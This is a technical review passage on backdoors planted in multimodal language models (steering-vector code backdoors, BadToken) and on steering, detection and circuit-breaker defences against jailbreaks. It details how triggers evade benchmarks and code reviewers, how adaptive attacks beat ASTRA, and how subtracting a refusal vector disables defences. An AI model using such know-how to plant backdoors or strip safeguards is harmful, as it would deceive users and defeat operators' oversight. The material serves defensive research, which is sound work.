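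The idea goes back to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced backdoors that survive retraining from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset an image classifier's weights and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked in 96.2% of attempts, while a backdoor stored in the weights worked in less than 2%.

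A steering backdoor should be less durable, because s represents refusal only in the model it was computed from. If someone retrained that model from scratch, s would be an arbitrary direction in the new model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes representations much less and doesn't change the trigger check, so the backdoor would probably survive it. Briglia and colleagues don't test this.

### Estimating the direction

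The vector s is a difference of means. For refusal, the researchers used 32 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request that the model had refused and a harmless one. To change how the model judges pictures, they kept the question fixed and used 50 images for each mean.

The refusal prompts contain only text, but the backdoor has to work on questions about images. The researchers therefore attached the same neutral image to every prompt when computing s, arguing that a vector computed from text alone might partly reflect the absence of an image.

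However, if leaving out the image shifts every representation by the same vector g, the shift cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other: (a + g) − (b + g) = a − b. The neutral image can therefore help only if having a picture changes the difference between the representations of harmful and harmless requests.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the neutral image evidently gave a better direction. On FineVision, a collection of instructions about images, the text-only vector produced refusals in 64.8% of cases, and the vector made with the neutral image did so in 98.7%. The text-only vector did no better at any other strength the researchers tried. In Qwen3-VL, the text-only vector reached 98.5%, but only at a higher strength. That may be because the two vectors differ in length, so the Qwen3-VL results don't show that the neutral image gave a better direction.

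### What the backdoor changed

The table shows attack success rates in percent for questions that contain the trigger.

| Intended effect | Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless questions | FineVision, 20,559 questions | 98.7 | 100 |
| Refusing harmless questions | TextVQA, 5,730 questions | 99.8 | 100 |
| Calling harmful images harmless | VHD11K, 9,000 images | 100 | 100 |
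| Calling harmful images harmless | HOD, 10,631 images | 100 | 100 |
| Naming a chosen car brand | Stanford Cars, 7,517 images | 99.8 | 99.1 |

An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". The researchers chose the steering strength based on results from these same tests, so the figures are close to the best the method can do. At 1.5 times that strength, LLaVA's refusal rate fell to 12.9% on FineVision and 7.4% on TextVQA, because steering too strongly disrupts the model's writing.

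The results on harmful images have a weakness that also came up in MRT's control experiment. The researchers computed the vector from images that the model had judged correctly when asked "Is this image harmful?" The model had answered "Yes" for one group and "No" for the other, so the difference between the groups includes a push towards the word "No". Every test image was harmful and any answer beginning with "No" counted as a success, so a vector that made the model say "No" to everything would also score 100%.

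Asking "Is this image safe?" would help distinguish the two explanations. The model would answer "Yes" if the vector made it classify the image as harmless, but would correctly answer "No" if the vector only pushed it towards that word. Briglia and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly affects the model's safety judgement, but they don't report such a test. The difference may not matter to an attacker who knows exactly how a moderation service words its question.

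For the brand experiment, the researchers picked BMW at random and tested the models on photographs of other makes. An answer counted as a success if it mentioned BMW and not the true brand, so even an incoherent answer could count. At the highest steering strength, Qwen3-VL scored 100% but produced incoherent text, so the researchers used a lower strength, which gave 99.1%. LLaVA was more sensitive to steering strength, and doubling its best strength reduced its success rate from 99.8% to zero.

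They also applied the method to BLIP, a model that ranks pictures by how well they match a written query. With the trigger in the query, the share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%. A vector for the opposite direction raised the share showing men from 30.8% to 75.9%.

The search results also became much worse. The share of queries for which the correct picture came first fell from 34.8% to 11.7% after the first of these edits, and from 44.8% to 15.6% after the second. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a query about a man can't return the right picture first if the top result shows a woman. But users of a search engine might well notice the decline.

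### Why the brand edit comes later

The refusal edit is at layer 14 of 32 in LLaVA and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL. The brand edit is at layers 28 and 32. Briglia and colleagues explain that refusal is a general way of responding, which the middle layers determine, whereas a brand name is a specific association that forms later. A late edit can also change the name without disturbing the visual features that earlier layers extract.

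This fits Khayatan and colleagues' finding that adding a vector at the last layer raises a particular word's score by a fixed amount, whatever the picture shows. The brand vector may work similarly, by making "BMW" a more likely answer without making the car look like a BMW to the model.

The evidence for the explanation is indirect. The researchers chose the refusal layers by testing how strongly edits at different layers affected refusals, but chose the brand layers by measuring how similar the representations were. They don't report how well the brand edit works at layers 14 and 24.

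They did compare layers for BLIP. Editing at layer 9 instead of layer 6 raised the share of women among the top results to 90.4%, but the correct picture then came first for only 1% of queries. A ranking depends on the whole description of a scene, so a late edit can damage it more than a one-word answer.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

If the trigger is absent, T(x) is zero, so h′ = h and the model's output is unchanged. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same, and testing the model on more questions won't reveal the hidden direction unless one of them contains the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester looking for a backdoor in a language model would have to guess the trigger.

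A tester may be able to guess the triggers for the backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built. The refusal trigger was an everyday word, which could easily occur in a benchmark's questions and cause a noticeable run of refusals. Each trigger is also a single token, so a tester could run every token in the model's vocabulary through both the downloaded code and a trusted version, using the same weights, and compare the representations. This test requires a trusted version and would not rule out more complex triggers.

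### BadToken: a backdoor in the weights

An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, leaving the code unchanged. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and a second LMM, using a trigger in the image. The attacker needs white-box access to train the backdoor, and then needs only an image with the trigger to activate it.

The substitution attack is meant to make the model replace one word with another, such as "dog" with "cat", without changing the rest of its answer. An answer that wouldn't have mentioned a dog should stay the same. In a driving scenario, this attack could make the model call a red traffic light green in an otherwise accurate description. The addition attack makes the model add a chosen text, such as a web address, to its normal answer.

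For LLaVA's image descriptions, the average success rate was 97.4% for substitution and 99.6% for addition. On short questions, the averages were 65.2% and 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that long additions are harder to attach to short answers. Each test had only 100 examples.

Training the backdoor changed the model's normal behaviour slightly. In the substitution experiments, one measure of caption quality on clean images fell from 5.96 to 5.32 on average. Freezing the vision encoder during training cut the success rate for replacing "dog" with "cat" from 98% to 26%, so the encoder probably has to learn to recognise the trigger.

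Training the model further on clean data may not remove such a backdoor. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 clean examples, the addition attack quickly lost its effect, but substitution still worked about 90% of the time after five passes through the data. The fine-tuned model also made the substitution in 15% of cases without the trigger, up from 1%, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

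The two attacks may differ because every clean example teaches the model where to end its answer, which directly conflicts with adding text. Replacing a single word conflicts with much less of the training data.

Cleaning the image before the model receives it helped only partly. Across four kinds of trigger, it lowered the attack's average success rate from 92.75% to 49.5% for substitution and from 84.25% to 51.75% for addition. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports similarly incomplete protection against BadNets, an older type of backdoor. Removing selected parts of a multimodal model reduced that attack's success rate from 98.2% to 71.3%, and a new training method reduced it to 53.0%. The training method is for developers who train a model on data they don't trust, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

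Checking only the type of input the attacker used to plant the backdoor may not be enough either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, found that images can activate a backdoor that an attacker trained into an LMM through text. The trigger check of Briglia and colleagues examines only text tokens, so it would probably miss an image that activates the backdoor.

### Finding the edit by reading the code

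An architectural backdoor is written in code that people can read, unlike a backdoor in the weights. To test whether people would notice one, Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students, a clean and an altered version of the files that define Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The hidden edit made up about 1% to 1.5% of each altered file.

The 14 participants first spent 15 minutes choosing the version they preferred, with no warning about a backdoor. Eight chose the altered Qwen3-VL file, ten chose the altered BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it in Qwen3-VL and nobody found it in BLIP. Several flagged harmless code instead.

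Fourteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate, as the researchers acknowledge. Childress and colleagues report that 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added structure in an earlier study by Langford and colleagues. The new study's task was easier than a real audit in that participants already had the right files, but five minutes is very little time for a security review of unfamiliar code.

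If a download is supposed to contain a standard model, a program can compare its code with the official release and list every difference, so a reviewer has to judge only those lines. Better still, the user can discard the supplied code and load the weights with the official version, which never calculates T(x). Neither method works for a new architecture that has no trusted version of the code.

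Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest of the model-sharing sites they examined. Across five such sites, they found about 45,000 repositories with custom code.

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but its scanners look for known patterns. None of the five sites fully isolates a model's code from the user's computer, and Siddiq and colleagues recommend isolating it by default. Isolation would stop malicious code from stealing passwords or deleting files, but it would not stop a hidden steering vector, which only adds numbers inside the model and affects the outside world through the model's answers.

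### Monitoring the path through the layers

Briglia and colleagues recommend auditing a model's executable code as well as its weights. Their automated system, however, examines the running model. It relies on representations usually changing direction only a little from one layer to the next, so a sudden change caused by a steering vector may stand out.

Suppose a representation is (10, 1) at one layer and (10, 2) at the next. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.995. If a hidden edit adds (0, 10) at the second layer, the second vector becomes (10, 12) and the similarity falls to 0.71.

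The system records such similarities throughout the network, which gives 12 numbers for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL. An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that differ too much from it. The defender needs white-box access to the running model, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have examples of the attack.

| Model and attack | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
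|---|---|---|
| BLIP, biased ranking | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusal | 100% (500 of 500) | 2.6% |

The false alarms could be a serious problem. If one in 10,000 questions to Qwen3-VL contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 260 false alarms for every correct one. For BLIP, the figure would be more than 1,000.

The system can make alerts easier to check by estimating which word contributed most to the anomaly. For Qwen3-VL, it picked the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing the word it picked cleared the alert in 491. For BLIP, it picked the right word in 94.0% of cases, and removing or correcting that word cleared the alert in 87.8%. An investigator could ask the model the same question with and without the suspicious word and compare the answers. Seeing the same word across many alerts would also help to distinguish a real backdoor from random false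 alarms.

None of the clean questions in the Qwen3-VL test contained the trigger word, so the detector might be responding partly to the word itself. Removing the word would clear the alert whether the detector was responding to the word or to the steering. Running the triggered questions through the original model would show how much of the anomaly comes from the steering.

The researchers tested the detector on only two attacks, each of which adds a vector at a single layer. They warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could weaken the signal it relies on. The detector also can't confirm that a model has no backdoor before it is used, because it detects the backdoor only when someone enters the trigger.

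### Malicious models in circulation

Attackers already use model-sharing sites to distribute ordinary malware. In May 2026, security researchers found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a program for stealing passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository showed over 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, though the number was almost certainly inflated.

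Evidence of architectural backdoors outside the laboratory is much weaker. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner checked 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. Some warnings concerned structures resembling architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that a trigger could activate any of these structures.

The setting meant to block unreviewed model code has also had flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several in a library for image generators. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, found that some versions of the widely used Transformers library saved a model's code to the user's disk before checking for permission. Users need to keep these libraries up to date. Siddiq and colleagues also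 advise developers to specify the exact version of a model they load, so that no one can silently replace its code later.

A user who replaces the supplied code with a trusted version still has other files to check. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor in the chat template, a file that arranges the user's message before the model processes it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with the example texts people share for computing steering vectors, so that a vector meant to change an answer's formatting also weakens the model's refusals.

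## Steering models away from harmful answers, and testing that defence

A refusal vector can make a backdoored model reject harmless questions, but it can also help an ordinary model reject harmful ones. The developer computes a direction linked to refusals or to harmful answers, then adds or subtracts it while the model runs. This is meant to stop jailbreaks, including those that use altered images. Both steps require white-box access.

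In tests on open LMMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters, steering defences have often cut the rate of harmful answers from more than half to about a tenth. They work less well against attackers who know about them, and they can't stop someone who controls the running model.

### From a fixed push to an adaptive one

The simplest form of steering adds a vector λr to the model's representations, where r is the mean representation of refused requests minus the mean representation of answered requests, and λ sets the strength.

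Adding the same vector to the representation of every request can make the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose the second entry of a representation measures the tendency to refuse, and the model refuses whenever that entry exceeds 3. A jailbreak has lowered a harmful request to (5, 1), while a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program is at (4, 2). Adding λr = (0, 2.5) moves them to (5, 3.5) and (4, 4.5), so the model now refuses both.

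In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues measured this side effect with harmless requests whose pictures or wording might seem risky. One was for a travel brochure about a family beach, with a picture that included cigarettes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 9% of such requests on average without steering and 18% with a fixed push along 20 concept directions. The push also lowered its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, from 54.6% to 44.1%. With a written safety instruction instead, the model refused 22% of the harmless requests but lost less accuracy on MMMU.

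*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024), presented at CVPR 2025, introduces ASTRA, which varies how strongly it steers the model depending on the input. The researchers started with 16 images altered to cause jailbreaks. They hid random sets of visual tokens in each image and measured how this changed the probability of an answer that began with "Sure". This identified the 15 tokens that contributed most to the jailbreak. They then took the model's representation with the whole image and subtracted its representation with those tokens hidden. Averaging these differences over the images gave a harmful direction v.

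While the model writes its answer, ASTRA changes the representation h of each new token to

h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average representation over many inputs, α sets the strength of the steering, and cos is cosine similarity. If h differs from h₀ in the direction of v, ASTRA pushes it back. Otherwise the maximum is zero and h stays the same.

For example, let the average be h₀ = (9, 1), with v = (0, 1) and α = 0.5. A representation h = (12, 5) differs from the average by (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v. The length of h is 13, so ASTRA subtracts 0.5 × 0.8 × 13 = 5.2 from the second entry, giving (12, −0.2). A representation of (12, 0) differs from the average by (3, −1), which points away from v, so ASTRA leaves that representation unchanged.

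The average matters because representations of different inputs tend to lie close together and far from zero, so they all point in nearly the same direction when measured from zero. When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 72.73% of requests using ASTRA without h₀ and 15.45% with it.

ASTRA can't avoid affecting some harmless inputs. If h₀ is the average of ordinary inputs, their differences from h₀ must average to zero. Unless all of these differences are perpendicular to v, some will point slightly towards it, and ASTRA will steer the model slightly on those inputs. The effect on ordinary use was usually minor. On MM-Vet, a test of general abilities with pictures, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 49.13 to 48.66 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 32.62 to 30.55. Neither model did worse on XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous.

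### NullSteer: no push for known harmless inputs

NullSteer aims for a mathematical guarantee that steering leaves harmless inputs alone. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, use the edit

h′ = h + λΔ̃Ph

The matrix P removes from h everything that can be built from a collection of harmless examples. Another matrix, Δ̃, turns the remainder into a push towards refusal. For a harmless example the remainder is zero, so there is no push.

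To construct P, the researchers put the representations of the harmless examples side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. A direction x belongs to the null space if it is perpendicular to all of them, which means xᵀH_b = 0. With many examples H_b is very large, so they work with H_bH_bᵀ, whose size depends only on the length of a representation. The two matrices have the same null space. If xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0, then multiplying by x gives ‖H_bᵀx‖² = 0, which is possible only if x is perpendicular to every example. The eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with zero or nearly zero eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix Û, and

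P = ÛÛᵀ

In two dimensions, suppose the harmless examples are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). They all lie along the first axis, so P sets the first entry to zero and keeps the second. A malicious request at (2, 3) becomes Ph = (0, 3). If the desired push for this request is (−6, 3), Δ̃ can be the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0, 1), which turns (0, 3) into (−6, 3). With λ = 1, the request moves to (2, 3) + (−6, 3) = (−4, 6). For the harmless example (2, 0), Ph is (0, 0), so the representation does not change.

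In the formula, P limits which part of the input can cause a push, but not the direction of the push. In the example, most of the push is along the first axis, which is the direction of the harmless examples. This differs from the paper's description of the steering as restricted to directions perpendicular to harmless representations.

The guarantee also covers only the collected examples and weighted sums of them. A new harmless request at (2, 0.5) would get a push of (−1, 0.5). Zhu and colleagues report that general performance stopped improving at about eight harmless examples. If they mean eight individual examples, P protects at most eight of several thousand dimensions, and most new requests will lie largely outside them. Their derivation assumes far more examples than dimensions, so they may be counting in larger units. But that many varied examples would leave few directions completely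 empty, making the guarantee only approximate.

The way the researchers fit Δ̃ may therefore do as much to protect harmless inputs. If H_m holds representations of malicious inputs and R holds the refusal targets, the main part of the fit minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term fits the matrix to produce the intended shift on malicious inputs. The penalty, weighted by α, keeps the matrix small, so directions that the malicious examples don't use have little effect on the edit.

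The full objective adds a term meant to discourage pushes along harmful directions, which the researchers identify much as ASTRA does. As printed, the term rewards pushes that resemble those directions, so the formula may contain a sign error. Removing the term raised the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 only slightly, from 7.32% to 8.36%.

The experiments use the same three models as ASTRA and mostly the same data. The table shows the percentage of 110 harmful requests that succeeded when the attacker could alter an image without limit, and the MM-Vet scores for ordinary use.

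| Model | Attack success, no defence | With ASTRA | With NullSteer | MM-Vet, no defence | With ASTRA | With NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.64 | 9.09 | 7.32 | 19.40 | 20.62 | 21.05 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.36 | 15.45 | 13.25 | 49.13 | 48.66 | 49.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.64 | 12.43 | 10.25 | 32.62 | 30.55 | 31.20 |

NullSteer did better than ASTRA on all three models and at all four limits on how far the attacker could alter the image, but by at most about three requests out of 110. It also kept the models' scores on XSTest's safe instructions at or slightly above their original levels and added less than 1% to the time per generated token.

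Another test had the models continue prompts and scored the toxicity of their text from 0 to 100. When the attack could change the image without limit, NullSteer lowered the average score from 52.12 to 2.89 for MiniGPT-4 and from 85.44 to 22.35 for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 scored 75 even with ordinary images, so the defence must be suppressing toxic text in general as well as undoing the attack.

Both defences were weaker when the picture showed the harmful content as typed words and a generated illustration. This attack succeeded against Qwen2-VL 61.25% of the time without a defence, 40.00% with ASTRA and 38.50% with NullSteer. The steering directions came from images with altered pixels, and evidently were only partly effective against a request that the model could read.

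### When to steer, which concepts, and which tokens

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSteer, which intervenes only when a classifier labels the input toxic. The classifier is a small network that estimates the probability that the input is toxic from the model's representation at one layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose the layer where the differences between toxic inputs and similar safe ones pointed most consistently in the same direction. If the estimate is at least 50%, a trained component called a refusal head changes the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words, making a refusal more likely.

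On VLSafe, a set of harmful requests with pictures, AutoSteer lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 60.0% to 4.2%. Keeping the refusal head on all the time lowered it to 2.0%, but also reduced accuracy on 500 everyday questions about photographs from 61.8% to 60.8%, a difference of only about five questions. AutoSteer left this accuracy unchanged, but everyday questions are a mild test because few of them sound dangerous. The classifier and the refusal head were also trained on VLSafe data, so a test on VLSafe favours them.

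The classifier can also miss an attack, in which case AutoSteer does not intervene. When only the image was toxic, AutoSteer lowered Chameleon-7B's attack success rate from 52.0% to 43.7%, while keeping the refusal head permanently active lowered it to 29.3%. Wu and colleagues found no layer in Chameleon from which a classifier could reliably recognise toxic images.

DACO, the system by Luo and colleagues, uses a dictionary of about 15,000 named concepts instead of a single harmful direction. For each concept, they computed a direction as the difference of means between matching and unrelated pairs of captions and images. They used these directions to initialise a sparse autoencoder, and then to sort the directions it learned into desirable and undesirable ones. For one request about breaking into a computer, the most active directions were closest to concepts such as "computer system", "violence"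 and "aggressiveness".

While the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer, DACO removes the undesirable components and adds the desirable ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the average safety score on a large jailbreak collection from 0.543 to 0.841, where 1 means every answer was safe. With the fixed push, the score was 0.675. With DACO, the model refused 11% of the harmless but risky-looking requests, close to the 9% it refused without steering. Its accuracy on MMMU fell from 54.6% to 52.1%.

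DACO removes an undesirable component only to the extent that it is present, so this change varies with the input. But according to the published formula, it adds the desirable directions at the same strength to every input. This may explain why increasing that strength made answers safer but also lowered MMMU scores. In the beach example, the steered model wrote the brochure, but only after an unrequested warning about smoking.

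Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) only rescales visual tokens, multiplying each by a weight between 0 and 1. For each new input, it runs a short search for weights that undo the image's effect of making the model less likely to refuse. The tokens most responsible for that effect are scaled down the most. In a test on 50 jailbreaks, DTR lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-Llama2-7B from 32% to 12%.

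Giving every visual token the same low weight would be simpler, but it damages the model's vision. With all weights at 0.1, the model described a man and a dog in a burning building as a man with a torch outside a warehouse. With DTR, it reported the man, the dog and the fire, though it also mentioned a fire extinguisher that wasn't in the picture.

### Detecting a jailbreak without editing anything

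A developer can also read the representations without changing them. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model may begin to represent a refusal internally even if it then complies. The method converts the representation of the prompt's last token at each layer into scores for all the words in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity between these scores and a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", shows how close that layer is to a refusal.

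The detector uses the range of layers where this similarity separates unsafe prompts from safe ones better than it does at the last layer. It combines the values from these layers into one score and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The model needs no further training, and the check finishes before the model generates any text.

Jiang and colleagues report HiddenDetect's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. For LLaVA, HiddenDetect scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with pictures, but 0.868 on XSTest, where safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. Its average over four tests was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. The best competing method averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 respectively.

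These figures don't show how many harmless requests a deployed detector would block, because that depends on the threshold. Detectors have an advantage over steering because a false alarm doesn't change the answer. The developer can send the request to a person or a slower check instead of refusing it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal and delay it to later layers, and that adding generated images delays it further. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later. They suggest that combining the image with the text takes up layers that would otherwise detect the danger. The correlation is consistent with this, but doesn't prove that the delay makes the attacks succeed.

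### Attackers who know about the defence

An attack prepared on an undefended model may fail only because the defence has changed the model. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows about the defence and prepares the image with it switched on. In the ASTRA and NullSteer tests, the attacker had the model's weights, the steering directions and the steering strength. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for images with pixel values changed by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255.

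| Model and defence | No defence | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, NullSteer | 49.09 | 13.58 | 19.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, ASTRA | 49.09 | 15.46 | 24.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA | 55.45 | 13.64 | 32.73 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASTRA | 71.82 | 18.18 | 59.09 |

On Qwen2-VL, the adaptive attack restored most of the harmful answers. It succeeded 58% to 69% of the time across the four limits on image changes, compared with 67% to 76% without any defence. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that ASTRA still provides robust protection in most cases fits the results for MiniGPT-4, but not those for Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three models. ASTRA did keep Qwen2-VL's toxicity scores well below the undefended level.

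The NullSteer paper reports adaptive attacks only on MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA held up best, so its results don't show whether the null-space constraint would help on Qwen2-VL. It would be risky to assume that it would, because the two defences performed similarly in the ordinary tests.

DTR did well in an adaptive test, in which the attacker designed images to cause jailbreaks while looking normal by DTR's own measure. The images jailbroke the undefended model 68% of the time and the defended one 18% of the time. DTR's developers argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, because an image that pulls the model away from refusal also becomes easier to recognise. The test covered only 50 requests and one model, and a different attack might balance the goals better.

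Such white-box attacks are realistic against a service built on open weights, where an attacker can also estimate a similar steering direction. Keeping the exact vector secret probably helps a little, but an attacker can develop the attack using an approximate one.

Low rates of harmful answers on a benchmark's original requests can also make a defence look safer than it is. *STEERPROBE* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested three steering defences, including NullSteer, and found that reworking the requests raised the average rate from 7.43% to 18.36%.

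A developer can combine steering with defences that clean the image or strengthen the vision encoder, since these act before the language model receives anything. An adaptive attacker would then have to get past both. The combination needs its own test, however, because cleaning an image also changes the representations that steering relies on.

### Training the defence into the weights

Circuit breakers use representations to train a model, and need no steering code afterwards. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare it with the one in training. For text that contains harmful answers, the training loss is

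max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old and h_new are the two models' representations of the same text. For harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖h_old − h_new‖. The model therefore learns to represent harmful answers differently while leaving everything else as it was.

Suppose the original representation of a harmful answer is (3, 4). The loss is zero if the new representation is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the original, or (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. Because the training specifies only what the new representation must not resemble, the protected model may switch to nonsense partway through an answer instead of politely refusing.

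Zou and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, training it on both text and image examples. They tested it with 133 harmful requests and white-box image attacks that could change each colour value by up to 32 steps. The protected model complied 84% less often than the original, and its scores on two tests of general ability stayed within 0.5% of the original's. A written safety instruction gave almost no protection against the attack and lowered one of those scores by 3.3%.

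On text-only models, the researchers compared editing representations with circuit breakers to only reading them. For the reading method, a small classifier checked every generated token and stopped the answer if it detected harm. They set its threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of ordinary requests. Across five settings, four of them attacks, Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers averaged 80.6% with neither method, 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 32.6%, 6.8% and 3.1%. Reading alone achieved most of the reduction seen with circuit breakers, though the attackers didn't know about the classifier and didn't try to deceive it.

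In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) later tested circuit breakers on Chameleon-7B, the native multimodal model with the narrow gate. They used protection trained only on text, then prepared new image attacks against the protected model. The table gives the percentage of 80 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Ordinary safety training | With circuit breakers |
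|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| A separate image for each request | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| One image for all requests | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| Refusal direction subtracted at runtime | 81.3 | 5.0 |

The protection clearly carried over from text to images. This makes sense because circuit breakers target the representation of a harmful answer, which may be similar whatever caused it. But the figures for separate images probably overstate the threat from outside attackers, because those attacks used a modified image input that an ordinary user couldn't reach. With the normal input, the attack success rate on the unprotected model fell from 71.3% to 47.5%.

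Rando and colleagues also found that the protected model often produced gibberish, which the software that judged the answers sometimes misclassified as a successful attack. They therefore didn't count answers with more than 15 special characters as harmful. This seems reasonable, since gibberish doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful plan, but it means that a low attack success rate doesn't imply a high rate of clear refusals. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, the protected model gave harmful answers to 5.0% of requests, refused 38.8%, and did neither for the remaining 56.2%.

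Ordinary safety fine-tuning can also work, depending on the model. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested VLGuard, which fine-tunes an LMM on safety examples, against an attack that writes the harmful request into the picture. VLGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 50.5% to zero on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 42% to 33% on Qwen-VL. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score hardly changed.

All these defences, whether they change the weights or act at runtime, target content that a model should never produce. Zou and colleagues point out that circuit breakers do not protect against an attack that only changes how a model labels a picture, because no label is harmful in itself. The same is true of refusal steering. If an altered image makes a model call a dog a cat, or a red traffic light green, the answer resembles neither a harmful request nor a refusal.

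### Who controls the switch

A hostile user can choose the input but can't prevent the steering code from running. Someone who controls the runtime can delete the line that adds λr or set λ to zero. They can also make λ negative, which turns the defence into an attack. In the first example of this section, the model would refuse a plainly harmful request at (5, 4) without steering. Subtracting (0, 2.5) instead of adding it moves the request to (5, 1.5), and the model answers.

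In Chameleon, subtracting the refusal direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 81.3%, more than any of the image attacks achieved. Rando and colleagues had to estimate the direction first, but an attacker can skip that step if a developer publishes a refusal vector along with an open model.

More selective defences are no harder to switch off. AutoSteer's strength setting can take either sign, and an attacker could raise the classifier's threshold until it never triggered. Reversing NullSteer might suit an attacker because the null-space constraint would still limit the steering's effect on harmless requests, so the model would seem normal in everyday use. This prediction follows from the formula, but the published experiments use NullSteer only as a defence.

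A steering vector could be saved in the model's file as a bias, which would remove the need for separate code, but anyone with the file could still subtract it. Circuit breakers are harder to reverse because they change how the model computes its representations, and no single added vector accounts for their effect. They limited the runtime attack on Chameleon to a 5.0% success rate, and reduced the success rate of a similar attack on the text-only Llama-3-8B from 91.2% to 8.7%. However, these attacks don't change the weights, and someone who has the weights can also train the model further or use the original version if it is still available.

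The value of runtime steering therefore depends on who is likely to attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use steering against hostile users, who can't access the code. If the company publishes the model, the steering code will still protect the users of any honest host, but it won't stop a host who wants harmful answers. An honest host also has to check that nobody has removed or altered the defence in the downloaded files, which is another reason to audit a model's code as well as its weights.

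Customers of a hosted service can't see whether the steering is on, but they can regularly send a fixed set of requests that the defended model should refuse, along with harmless requests that it should answer. A sudden change in the responses to either group would suggest that someone had altered the model or its steering. A dishonest operator could recognise the test requests and switch the defence on only for them, so customers should vary the wording and mix the tests with ordinary traffic.
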